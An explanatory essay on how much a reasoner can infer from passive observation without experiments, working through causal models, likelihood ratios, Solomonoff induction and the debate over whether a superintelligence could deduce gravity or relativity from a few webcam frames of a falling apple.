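# What a capable reasoner can infer from passive observation without experiments

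## Watching, experimenting and telling hypotheses apart

A reasoner can learn about the world by watching what happens, or by changing something and seeing what follows. Statisticians and philosophers of science have long asked how much a very capable reasoner could learn by watching alone. The question also matters in the study of risks from AI, where writers argue about superintelligence, a reasoner far better than the best humans at nearly all thinking tasks but still bound by the laws of physics. If thought can replace experiment, such a reasoner needs little contact with the world. It might work out new physics or new medicines from a few recordings and a library, as fast as it can think. (One well-known thought experiment imagines it starting from a few video frames of a falling apple.) If thought cannot replace experiment, even a superintelligence has to build instruments and wait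 for cells to grow, and whoever controls the laboratories has some control over what it learns.

### Passive observation and experiment

Passive observation means receiving data without influencing the process that produces them. An experiment, or intervention, means setting a variable and watching what follows. *Classifying Causal Structures* (Khanna, Ansanelli et al., 2023) illustrates the difference with the weather. Suppose someone repeatedly records whether the sky is cloudy, whether it is raining and whether the floor is wet. The correlations fit the ordinary account, in which clouds cause rain and rain wets the floor. They fit equally well with the reverse account, in which the wet floor causes the rain and the rain causes the clouds. More observations of the same three variables would not show which account is right. An experiment would, because pouring water on the floor on a sunny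 day does not make it rain.

Nobody believes the reverse account, because everyone has seen much more than three columns of records. People have watched rain arrive before the floor got wet, and they have seen floors get wet in dry weather. A burst pipe on a sunny day wets the floor just as the bucket does. Such an event is a natural experiment, which changes one variable much as an experimenter would, although nobody arranged it. Passive observers can learn a lot from natural experiments, but they cannot produce one when they need it. They also have to judge whether anything else changed at the same time. A pipe that bursts during a storm, for example, is less informative because rain is already falling.

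The standard notation for an experiment is do(X = x), which means that someone forces the variable X to take the value x. The computer scientist Judea Pearl made it the centre of a theory of causes. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels, which he labels seeing, doing and imagining. P(y | x) is the probability of y given that one has seen x, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y given that one has made x happen. A shop can estimate the first from its sales records, but these do not settle what would happen if it doubled its price tomorrow, because the circumstances that led to past price rises may also have affected the customers. Imagining covers questions such as whether aspirin stopped a particular headache. Even experiments cannot settle these, because nobody can run the same headache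 again without the pill. Pearl writes that passive observation alone cannot take a reasoner from seeing to doing, "regardless of how big the data". Theorems support this claim, although a reasoner who is willing to assume something about the causes can sometimes infer the effects of an action from observation.

Readers of laboratory reports are passive observers because they influence nothing, but they receive the results of somebody else's do(X = x). Pearl's own scheme for causal reasoning accepts data from controlled experiments alongside ordinary records. A person confined to a library, or a language model that has learned only from text, therefore has much better evidence than someone looking out of a window, because they have the results of a great many experiments that other people ran. This somewhat weakens Pearl's 2018 conclusion that machines which merely fit data stay at the level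 of seeing. That conclusion is strongest when all the data come from passive observation, but a good deal of text reports experimental results.

Readers cannot choose the experiment. Text answers only questions that somebody thought of and had the means to pursue, and it contains only a selected sample of those answers. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the effect of selection with a mechanic who sees only cars that won't start. Across all cars, flat batteries and broken starter motors are presumably unrelated. Among the cars in the mechanic's garage they are closely related, because if the battery is fine, the starter motor is probably to blame. Someone who reads only the results that scientists thought worth publishing similarly risks mistaking a pattern created by selection for one that holds in general.

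### Likelihood ratios and bits

Whether the evidence comes from watching or from experiment, it favours one hypothesis over another in the same way. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising beliefs, has a form that compares hypotheses in pairs:

odds of A against B after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

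The quantity in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* stresses that evidence affects the comparison only through this ratio, and gives the example of an HIV blood test that is positive for 99% of infected people and 5% of uninfected people. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 99 to 5, or about 20. The same result raises the chance of infection to 69% for a patient from a group in which 10% have the virus, but to only 2% for a patient from a group in which one in a thousand has it.

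Multiplying ratios is clumsy, so it helps to take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition (Yudkowsky 2016, *Bayes' rule*). With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit of evidence doubles the odds. The positive HIV test provides about 4.3 bits. Twenty independent yes-or-no answers, each of which halves the number of remaining hypotheses, provide 20 bits and single out one hypothesis among 2^20, or 1,048,576. *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* (Yudkowsky 2007) applies the same calculation to a lottery ticket with odds of about 131 million to one against winning. It finds that 28 bits of evidence would make the ticket a 2 to 1 favourite to win, and that 34 bits would justify better than 99% confidence.

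These numbers are small compared with the many millions of bits in a short video, but the arithmetic holds only when each answer halves the set of remaining hypotheses. If 99% of the remaining hypotheses predict the same answer, observing that answer removes only 1% of them, and repeating a known answer removes none. A video's bit count measures how much storage the file takes up, not how well it discriminates between two theories, so a large count doesn't mean that a good enough reasoner could infer almost anything from the video.

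When two hypotheses give the evidence the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Hypotheses that give every possible passive observation the same probability are observationally equivalent, so no amount of watching can change the odds between them. A watcher who starts at 3 to 1 in favour of one will still be at 3 to 1 after a trillion observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem by which accumulating evidence very probably drives the odds of a false hypothesis towards zero, whatever the starting odds, as long as they don't rule out the truth. The theorem requires the false hypothesis and the true one to make different predictions about the observations actually available. If they don't, any preference between the two has to come from the starting odds.

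### Two lamps

Observational equivalence can arise with only two variables. The usual tool for showing this is the structural causal model, a list of equations that define how each variable is produced from its direct causes and chance. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) writes the equation for each variable V as V = f(PA, U), where PA stands for V's direct causes (its "parents") and U for outside influences. To represent do(X = x), one replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged.

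Take two lamps, X on the left and Y on the right, with 1 for lit and 0 for dark. Each is lit half the time, and they agree 80% of the time. A patient watcher ends up with this table of frequencies:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X = 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

At least three structural causal models produce this distribution. In the first, X causes Y. A fair coin sets X, and Y copies X with a 20% chance of error. In the second, Y causes X. The coin sets Y, and X copies Y with the same chance of error. In the third, neither lamp affects the other. The coin sets a hidden switch Z, which X copies perfectly and Y copies with a 20% chance of error. (Statisticians call a common cause like Z a confounder.) In all three models, both lamps are lit with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the models also agree on the probabilities of the other three combinations. The likelihood ratio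 between any two models is therefore exactly 1 for every observation the watcher could make.

Suppose someone now lights the left lamp by hand. If X causes Y, the equation for Y still contains X, so Y is lit with probability 0.8. If Y causes X, the equation for Y does not contain X, so Y is lit with probability 0.5. The hidden-switch model also gives 0.5, because Z is still set by a coin toss. So do(X = 1) distinguishes "X causes Y" from the other two models, but it doesn't distinguish those two from each other. Lighting the right lamp by hand does.

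| Model | P(Y = 1) on seeing X = 1 | P(Y = 1) under do(X = 1) | P(X = 1) under do(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Hidden switch drives both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The experiment does not need many trials. If someone lights the left lamp 20 times and the right lamp comes on 16 times, the likelihood ratio in favour of "X causes Y" over either of the others is 1.6^16 × 0.4^4, or about 47. A million passive observations would leave the ratio at 1. Statisticians call something identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it uniquely. The true model among these three is identifiable from the two experiments together but not from watching.

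The direction of causation can't be worked out in the lamp example partly because each lamp is lit half the time. Lee and Spekkens (2015), in *Causal inference via algebraic geometry*, examine pairs of yes-or-no variables in which the effect is a copy of the cause with random flips. If we can assume this and rule out a hidden common cause, the four numbers in the table must satisfy one equation when X causes Y and a different equation when Y causes X, so a watcher can usually work out the direction. The lamps satisfy both equations, because every product in them equals 0.4 × 0.1. If the lamps were lit 70% of the time, for example, the direction might well show up in the records.

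The hidden switch is harder to rule out. Because X copies Z, the switch can reproduce any table that "X causes Y" produces, even or uneven. Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2024), in *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables*, call it well known that watching two variables cannot distinguish a direct cause from a hidden common one. They give the example of a drug whose users recover more often than other patients. The drug may work, or something unrecorded may make people likelier both to take it and to recover. Assigning the drug at random breaks the link between any such factor and who takes the drug. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) likewise prescribes intervening on X in the general case and seeing whether Y responds, though it mainly presents a method for guessing the answer from passive data.

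### Three ways in which watching can fail

The watcher cannot tell which model of the lamps is correct because the rival models predict the same data. More records or more intelligence would not help, since even a perfect reasoner would compute a likelihood ratio of 1. It would help to run an experiment, find a natural experiment, observe another variable (such as the wiring behind the panel), or make an assumption that rules out some of the models in advance.

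The problem occurs in practice. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image-recognition networks on 60,000 pictures of coloured handwritten digits in which ink colour was correlated with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. The researchers then edited individual digits so that shape and colour no longer matched, and the networks disagreed with the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, the same rate as a rule based only on colour. Further tests on unedited pictures would still have given perfect scores.

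Watching can also fail because the data carry too little information. The rival hypotheses make different predictions, but the observer hasn't yet seen enough to tell them apart. For example, when the task is to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 50.1% of the time, each toss provides on average about three millionths of a bit of evidence, so collecting ten bits takes around three and a half million tosses. A cleverer observer wastes less of the evidence but cannot extract more than the data contain. Khanzadeh and colleagues distinguish this case from the previous one: some combinations of circumstances have not turned up yet, and others never will unless someone intervenes. Waiting helps only with the first kind, but both leave the same gap in the record, so an observer may not know whether to keep waiting.

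Finally, the data may be enough to determine the answer, but finding it may take too much computation. A page of encrypted English normally contains enough information to identify a 128-bit key, because only one key turns the page into readable text. Trying the keys one by one could still take as many as 3.4 × 10^38 attempts. The entry on *amount of evidence* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, makes the general point that an ideal Bayesian superintelligence could say exactly how strongly some evidence supports a hypothesis, but the true calculation is usually intractable. Extra intelligence helps most directly here, because a better reasoner may spot a flaw in the cipher or think of the right hypothesis without first testing the wrong ones.

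Anyone who claims that a superintelligence could skip experiments has to show three things: that it would have enough data, that it could do the necessary computation, and that its observations would distinguish between competing hypotheses. Counting the bits in a video addresses at most the first, and pointing to the speed of a machine's thought addresses the second. Neither addresses the third, which is the problem in the lamp example.

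## The thought experiment of the falling apple

The video frames of a falling apple come from *That Alien Message* (2008), a parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, the stars begin to change, with one star each second becoming either 256 times brighter or dimmer. People interpret the changes as a binary message and record it. The message stops after about a month and a half, at 4,194,304 bits, which fit naturally into a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each. A second grid arrives ten years later, and more follow.

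The physicists spend the first ten years on the first grid and develop two theories. In one, the grid is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. In the other, it is a cellular automaton, a lattice of cells that change from one moment to the next by a fixed rule. To guard against theories that merely fit the noise, they show bright students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' models predict the other 224. The students rediscover both theories and find nothing better. When the second grid arrives, its first 128 bits are enough to show that it fits small movements in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like what the leading automata would produce. The third grid shows how the movements speed up and slow down, which forces a major revision of the physics. The fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expected.

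The civilisation in the thought experiment infers a great deal from observation alone. But a planet full of geniuses thought for ten years without being able to choose between the two theories. The next 128 bits let them choose, because the theories predicted different second grids. The civilisation also has mathematics, telescopes and its own physics before the first star flickers, so it does not start from nothing.

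Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used sensory data very inefficiently. He writes that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time) by the third frame. The theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps less favored than Newtonian mechanics. A single frame might be enough if it also showed how a blade of grass bends.

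Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits to what a reasoner can infer from data. On average, each additional bit eliminates at most half of the remaining probability, and a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version. But he objects that people hear "limited" and assume the limit is near human performance. It could be far higher, just as a supernova has limited power but would still overwhelm a flame-retardant suit.

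It takes at least three frames to show acceleration. At 30 frames per second, a falling apple drops about 1.1 centimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. If the picture is 1,920 pixels wide and spans a metre of the room, that is about 21 pixels, which is easy to measure. But a watcher with no other information can't convert pixels to centimetres or frames to seconds, so it learns only that the drop per frame grew by about a seventh of an apple's width. It also needs at least a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant, because any three positions fit some constant acceleration exactly.

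### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, as his standard for how much a perfect reasoner could infer from the data. The method treats every hypothesis as a computer program that prints a stream of bits, and it considers all such programs at once.

Each program needs a starting weight. Imagine feeding a general-purpose computer a series of coin flips in place of a program. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of L bits is 2^−L, and that is the program's weight. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gets about a millionth, so simple hypotheses start far ahead of complicated ones. (No program may be the beginning of another, or the weights could add up to more than 1.)

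Whenever a new bit arrives, the method discards every program that printed a different bit. To predict the next bit, it compares the total weight of the surviving programs that print a 1 next with the total weight of those that print a 0. Yudkowsky writes that applying this method to the flickering stars would mean simulating every universe with simple physics and looking for the ones that contain an Earth whose stars flicker in the observed order.

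The method works well because it can make only a limited number of mistakes. Suppose that a program of K bits prints the true stream. The method never discards that program, so the total surviving weight never falls below 2^−K. But each time the method gives a probability of one half or less to the bit that then arrives, it loses at least half of the surviving weight. This can happen at most K times, however long the stream runs. If a 1,000-bit program generates the stream, the method makes at most 1,000 such mistakes.

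The usual version of the theorem adds up squared errors and allows the true process to involve chance. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, states it in a form equivalent to this:

sum over all time of the expected (predicted probability − true probability)² ≤ (ln 2 ÷ 2) × K

K is now the description length of the true process, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Since ln 2 ÷ 2 is about 0.347, the total for a 1,000-bit law is at most about 347. A forecast that misses the true probability by ten percentage points adds 0.01 to this total. The lecture slides *Universal Learning* prove the version without chance in a few lines, using the same fact about the surviving weight.

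One uncompressed frame from the webcam described above is about 50 million bits, so a total error of 347 looks tiny. This is the best formal support for Yudkowsky's intuition. If a short program generates the pixels, a perfect reasoner makes a limited number of mistakes and then predicts almost perfectly forever.

### What the error bound leaves open

The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors occur. If the webcam showed an apple hanging from a branch for a year, a Solomonoff predictor would soon forecast each frame almost perfectly but learn very little about falling. It would make most of its mistakes about gravity later, when the stalk broke.

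The theorem also applies only to the stream that the predictor observes. Given the record of the two lamps from the previous section, the method would quickly learn the frequencies but never which lamp controls the other. If one of the rival models takes 10 bits more to write down than the other, it starts at odds of 1 to 1,024 and stays there, because both fit the record equally well. The method would forecast the record very accurately, but its forecast of what happens when someone lights the left lamp by hand would depend on which model was shorter.

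Which model is shorter depends on the computer that runs the programs. A law that takes 1,000 bits on one machine may take 1,300 on another, which shrinks its weight by a factor of 2^300. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) points out that, with a suitable choice of machine, Solomonoff's probabilities can take any pattern on sequences of a fixed finite length, such as the three frames.

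Their own example also has three data points. An unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, and an observer has seen it leave 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. About 288 quintillion rules fit these observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. One of these rules takes the remainder of a cubic formula after division by 19, and it turns 0 into 9. Most people would expect 0 to stay unchanged, but that preference comes from the observer, since the cubic rule fits the data just as well.

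Other writers think that the choice of machine hardly matters. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in this field prove only theorems that are true for every universal machine, and the theory's predictions are the ones that don't change with the machine. This is a good defence for long streams, in which the data eventually outweigh any difference in starting weights, but a poor one for streams as short as the three frames, which cover less than a tenth of a second. Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends Solomonoff's method but accepts that the starting weights can matter a great deal in the short term. The dependence on the machine is worse for reasoners that act as well as predict. Leike and Hutter (2015), as summarised in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), gave examples of how any behaviour in any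 environment can count as optimal on some machine.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring the length of a description relative to the information a reasoner already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but for someone who has memorised the play, the words "text of Hamlet" are enough to specify it. By this measure, how long a description of general relativity must be depends on how much mathematics the superintelligence knows before it switches on the webcam.

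Finally, no computer can run the method. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, another program can compute its forecast at each step and make the next bit one to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The resulting stream has a computable pattern that the predictor never learns. Solomonoff's method is immune to this construction only because it is uncomputable. A real superintelligence would have to use an approximation, and the bound of 347 doesn't automatically apply to approximations.

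### titotal's reply

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a 2023 post by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal, reads the apple passage as a claim about probabilities. On this reading, the superintelligence would rate Newtonian gravity as highly likely after three frames and no other information, and would give general relativity a decent chance after one frame of an apple and one of grass. This is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky wrote, and titotal acknowledges a weaker reading in which the machine merely invents the equations. But a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, and in titotal's view the important question is whether the reasoner could use what it learned from the frames.

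titotal grants that a machine could learn a lot from the first few pictures. The first one rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly before the second picture, the markings near its middle shift more than those near its edge, and some disappear round one side while others appear on the opposite side. titotal thinks a machine could guess from this that it was looking at a solid three-dimensional object. Further pictures soon add much less information. Once 20 frames have shown an apple falling with constant acceleration, the 21st adds almost nothing. A better camera doesn't necessarily help either, since a 400-megapixel picture taken with the lens cap on contains no more information than one from a toy camera.

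Even an accurate measurement of the fall would not identify its cause. The camera might be in a spaceship that accelerates at a steady rate, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. These hypotheses are not quite observationally equivalent to Newtonian gravity, in which the Earth's pull weakens with height. But if two apples start one metre apart, one above the other, and each falls a metre, the weakening changes the gap between them by only about 0.0003 millimetres, which is less than a thousandth of a pixel in the set-up above. The data are therefore too weak, in the sense of the previous section, to separate the hypotheses, though a far better camera could in principle do so.

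The accelerating room also supports Yudkowsky's argument in one respect. Einstein built general relativity on the idea that nobody in a small closed room can tell gravity from acceleration. A reasoner that noticed that it could not tell them apart would already have one of the theory's main ideas, though no evidence for it.

titotal also argues that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, counts against Newton. To explain the fall by the attraction of masses, the machine has to assume an object outside the picture that is 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it, and millions of times further away. Against Solomonoff induction this argument is weak, because the penalty there is for long descriptions and large numbers can have short ones. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, estimates that it takes only about 75 bits to single out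 the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed. An unseen planet is cheap by comparison with most things. The trouble is that in three frames it buys nothing, since "everything speeds up by the same amount per frame" predicts the same pixels and takes fewer bits.

At the end of the post, titotal reveals that both pictures are computer-generated. The apple comes from an animation and the grass from a project in the 3D program Blender, and the code behind them contains neither Newtonian nor relativistic gravity. So nobody could have deduced relativity from those pictures. Commenters replied that real apples need chemistry, which a purely Newtonian world could not support, and that even an animation is evidence of a world with animators in it. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on already knowing what an apple is. The trick shows that pictures like these can come from a process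 without gravity, so they can't prove that gravity is at work, but it doesn't show whether a machine could think of the theory.

### The pull between two apples

The post's main calculation asks whether a webcam could detect apples attracting each other. titotal takes two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart. Newton's law gives the force between them as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

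The post gives about the same force, but then uses the same number for the acceleration. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so with a mass of 0.1 kg the number should be ten times larger. The mistake affects the figures that depend on the acceleration.

| | titotal's figure | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Force on each apple | 2 × 10⁻¹² N | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² N |
| Acceleration of each apple | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
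| Distance each apple moves in 10 seconds | 1 ångström | 13 ångströms |
| Time until they collide, with no other forces | 5 days | about 30 hours |

The attraction between the apples is still far too small to see in a video. A movement of 13 ångströms, or 13 ten-billionths of a metre, is about 1/400,000 of a pixel. titotal puts the force of a gentle breeze on an apple at 0.02 newtons, about seven billion times the attraction. Averaging over a huge number of videos would not necessarily help. It would remove the effect of random gusts, but two apples side by side also change the flow of air around them, which might push them together every time. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish used balls of about 160 kg, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

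titotal goes on to suggest that two apples falling side by side without approaching each other are evidence against Newtonian gravity. That is true only up to a point. A watcher who doesn't know the strength of gravity can rule out versions of the law in which apples visibly attract each other. The correct version predicts that nothing visible will happen, so seeing nothing doesn't count against it.

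### How simple relativity is

A webcam has even less chance of distinguishing Newton's theory from Einstein's. For an apple moving at three metres per second, the relativistic corrections that depend on its speed are about one part in 10^16. The frames therefore leave the odds between the two theories at their starting values. If general relativity takes 10 bits more to state than Newtonian gravity, the odds against it are about a thousand to one. If it takes 100 bits more, they are about 10^30 to one, and it is hard to see how such a hypothesis could be under direct consideration.

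The best exchange in the comments on the post is about this difference. One commenter argued that Newton's inverse-square law is also a prediction of general relativity, to a close approximation, so observing it favours neither theory. People treat Newton's as the default because they learn it first. Einstein's equation fits on one line:

Rμν − ½Rgμν + Λgμν = κTμν

titotal answered that Newton's law needs far fewer symbols and that a programmer who wanted to simulate a falling apple would write fewer lines of code for it. (Fewer still would be needed for a constant downward force.) The commenter replied that this confuses how short a law is with how easy it is to compute. Physicists regard the theory of the force inside atomic nuclei as elegant, although nobody knows how to solve its equations in general. The commenter also suspected titotal of treating flat space as free and charging only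 for curved space.

Both sides have a point. Each symbol in the one-line equation stands for a construction that takes some work to define. In *Is Einstein's Theory of General Relativity Truly Elegant?*, the physicist Strassler (2023) adds that the theory is very elegant as long as gravity is weak, which keeps the equations simple, and one ignores dark energy. But a reasoner who already has the definitions doesn't have to work them out again. The commenter imagined a superintelligence that had spent many lifetimes on curved geometry, and on the measure that Ebtekar and colleagues propose, Einstein's equation would be short for such a reasoner. It could develop the mathematics without a webcam, and Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry decades before Einstein used it.

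The commenter and titotal disagreed less than it first appeared. Eventually titotal conceded that relativity might be the simpler theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew, including Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism and the experiments on the speed of light. Three frames of an apple contain none of this. The commenter declined to defend the three-frame claim and thought Yudkowsky sometimes overstates a point that would hold in a weaker form.

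### More to look at

Some people who side with Yudkowsky would give the machine more data, and argue that a few minutes of ordinary video would be enough to derive Newtonian physics and probably relativity too. Three minutes at 30 frames per second is 5,400 frames, and if they show things colliding, rolling, swinging and splashing, they contain many small natural experiments. It seems plausible that the machine could derive Newton's laws of motion from these. It is less plausible that it could discover that gravity weakens with distance, since everything in a room is at nearly the same distance from the centre of the Earth. The motion of slow objects is of almost no use for deriving relativity, however long the video runs.

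Another commenter thought light might be a better route, since the fall itself held only a tiny part of the useful information. They suggested starting from the play of light on the apple, going on to Maxwell's equations and reaching relativity from there. Einstein also reached special relativity through Maxwell's equations. But an ordinary webcam records only three numbers for each point, the brightness through a red, a green and a blue filter, and titotal pointed out that nobody can reconstruct a spectrum from three numbers. A commenter who had counted on the apple's spectrum agreed that the problem becomes much harder without a spectrograph.

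Unlike objects in a room, the Moon and planets move at very different distances, so a reasoner who watched their paths over months and years could infer how gravity weakens with distance, as astronomers did. Ordinary pictures of the night sky can't show gravity bending starlight, which was among the first evidence for relativity, although it has been claimed that any picture does. The bending is 1.75 arcseconds for light that grazes the Sun, but only about 0.004 arcseconds at a right angle to the Sun's direction, and even less in the part of the sky visible at midnight. One pixel of a typical webcam covers about 100 arcseconds.

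Another commenter cited astronomy as an example of what a superintelligence might do with little data, since astronomers find planets from a slight dimming of their stars and work out what stars are made of from their light. titotal replied that these inferences depend on much experimental work on Earth. Astronomers can recognise hydrogen in a star because people have examined the light of hydrogen in a laboratory.

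### From laws to pixels

So far the argument has been about the length of the laws. But a Solomonoff predictor has to predict pixels, which a law of gravity can't do by itself. The hypothesis must also describe a camera on a planet with apples, including where the camera is, which way it points, and how it turns light into numbers. This part is usually called "bridge rules" because it connects the laws with the observations.

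A commenter made this into an objection during a discussion of AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff induction in choosing its actions. The commenter argued that bridge rules make up most of the length of any hypothesis AIXI considers, and that AIXI penalises a bit of bridge rule as much as a bit of physics. AIXI would therefore probably respond to a few frames of an apple by favouring worlds whose laws are more complicated than Newton's but easier to connect to the pixels. An example would be a flat world that is only a grid of coloured points, with no camera, light or planet, in which red patches slide downwards at increasing speed.

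Hutter's formal rule for choosing theories includes the same penalty. It adds the length of the program that generates the universe to the length of the program that extracts a particular observer's experience from it, and prefers the theory with the smallest total. Hutter also uses a video camera to stand in for an observer. The estimates in this debate are guesses, but they give an idea of the scale.

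| Part of the hypothesis | Estimated length in bits |
|---|---|
| Laws of physics, figure that a commenter attributes to Yudkowsky | 500 |
| Laws of physics, shortest program (Hutter) | 16,000 |
| Laws of physics, straightforward ten-page program (Hutter) | 160,000 |
| Which star, planet and person is observing (Hutter) | 111 |
| Bridge rules, "a megabyte" (a commenter who thinks them manageable) | 8,000,000 |

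Specifying the location takes few bits. The rest of the bridge rules may take a great many, and the last figure comes from someone who was arguing against the objection. Those bits raise the error bound, because K in the theorem is the length of the whole process that produces the stream, including the camera. The total of 347 applies only if 1,000 bits cover everything. For a process of 8 million bits, the limit is about 2.8 million.

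The law of gravity can do little to shorten a description of the apple's motion over three frames. Without any notion of acceleration, a predictor would misplace the apple in the third frame by 21 pixels, and a correction of that size takes about five bits to write down. Encoding the physics would take thousands of bits, so it would have to save far more elsewhere in the picture, in describing the shading of the apple or the way light passes through a drop of water on its skin. Perhaps it would, but nobody in the discussion did the calculation. The commenter who defended the megabyte said that a proper analysis would take much more effort.

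The objection weakens as the record grows, because bridge rules add to a hypothesis's length only once, while the hypothesis can save bits on every new observation. Hutter illustrates this with the astronomical tables available in 1600. A model with the Sun at the centre needs an extra calculation to convert the planets' motions into what people see from Earth. The model is still the better one if its laws are shorter by more than the length of that calculation, and its greater accuracy saves further bits across all the tables. With only three nights of observations, the Earth-centred model might well have been the better one.

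### Inventing, ranking and acting

Yudkowsky's sentence is defensible as a claim about invention. A machine that went through short mathematical laws would eventually reach Einstein's equation, and it could keep the equation on a list. The apple matters little here, because the equation would also be on the list if the webcam had shown a rolling marble. Whether the machine would reach it by the third frame depends on how much it can compute between frames. The people in the story have ten years for each grid, while a webcam's frames are a thirtieth of a second apart.

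*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, raises this difficulty. It distinguishes between what data implies and what a reasoner could feasibly work out from it. Even if three pictures of an apple were mathematically sufficient for a theory of gravity, the writer doubts that any superintelligence would find it, because each step of reasoning has to build on earlier ones. The essay also questions whether anything could be superintelligent and know nothing, since intelligence consists largely of stored knowledge. The argument is persuasive for a mind that starts from nothing, but less so for one that has already had time to do mathematics. The essay does not estimate how many steps the discovery would take.

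The claim titotal attacks, that the machine would rank relativity highly, is wrong if the machine sees only three frames. Constant acceleration explains the fall with fewer bits than either Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity, and the fall doesn't change the odds between those two theories. A long record of the sky would rank both above constant acceleration. Einstein's theory would rank above Newton's only with observations on which the two differ measurably, such as precise positions of Mercury over many decades.

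A reasoner needs to know more to act on a theory than to predict the apple's next frame, which any of the hypotheses can do. Someone who wants to put a satellite into orbit has to know how gravity changes with height, and the constant-acceleration hypothesis is badly wrong about this. Designing a navigation satellite also requires general relativity, because the satellite's clock gains about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground. A reasoner who gave relativity a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true would have no good reason to correct for this before testing a clock in orbit. In Yudkowsky's story, too, the watchers act on the other universe only after gaining access to its internet, where they read its physicists' papers and learn from those physicists' experiments.

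## Proofs that watching cannot separate some hypotheses

With three or more variables, rather than just the two lamps, the records can contain patterns that reveal which way some of the causes run. Mathematicians have proved how much these patterns can reveal, however long someone watches. Similar proofs cover what observation can and cannot reveal about the shape of the universe and about what people want.

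### Graphs with the same independences

A causal graph is a structural causal model without the equations. It has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. A watcher can't see the arrows, but can see whether two variables vary together, and whether they still do among cases with the same value of a third variable. If they don't, the two are conditionally independent given the third.

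In the weather example, cloudy skies and wet floors go together. But if clouds affect the floor only through rain, then once you know whether it is raining, looking at the sky doesn't help you predict whether the floor is wet. The chain clouds → rain → floor implies this conditional independence. The reversed chain and a fork in which rain causes both the clouds and the wet floor imply it too, so you can't distinguish the three by observing it.

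The mechanic's cars show the opposite pattern. A flat battery and a broken starter motor are unrelated across all cars, but related among the cars that won't start. There are four ways to draw the arrows on two links, and only the one with both arrows pointing at the middle variable produces this pattern. This arrangement is called a collider, and it is unshielded if no arrow directly connects the two causes. An observer who finds the pattern and can rule out hidden causes learns the direction of both arrows without an experiment.

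Verma and Pearl (1990) showed in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that two graphs without loops imply the same conditional independences exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same unshielded colliders. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent. Unlimited records can narrow the possibilities to one class of equivalent graphs if the watcher assumes that no unrecorded variable affects two recorded ones, and that every independence in the data comes from the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. To narrow them further, the watcher has to experiment or assume something about the form of the equations.

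With three variables it is easy to list everything:

| Links | Graphs | Equivalence classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | one class of 1 |
| One | 6 | three classes of 2 |
| Two | 12 | three classes of 3, and three colliders in classes of their own |
| Three | 6 | one class of 6 |

The 25 possible directed acyclic graphs on three variables fall into 11 classes, and a passive observer can identify only four of the graphs outright: the three colliders and the graph with no links. If every pair of variables is linked, there are no independences to find, and all six orderings of the variables remain possible.

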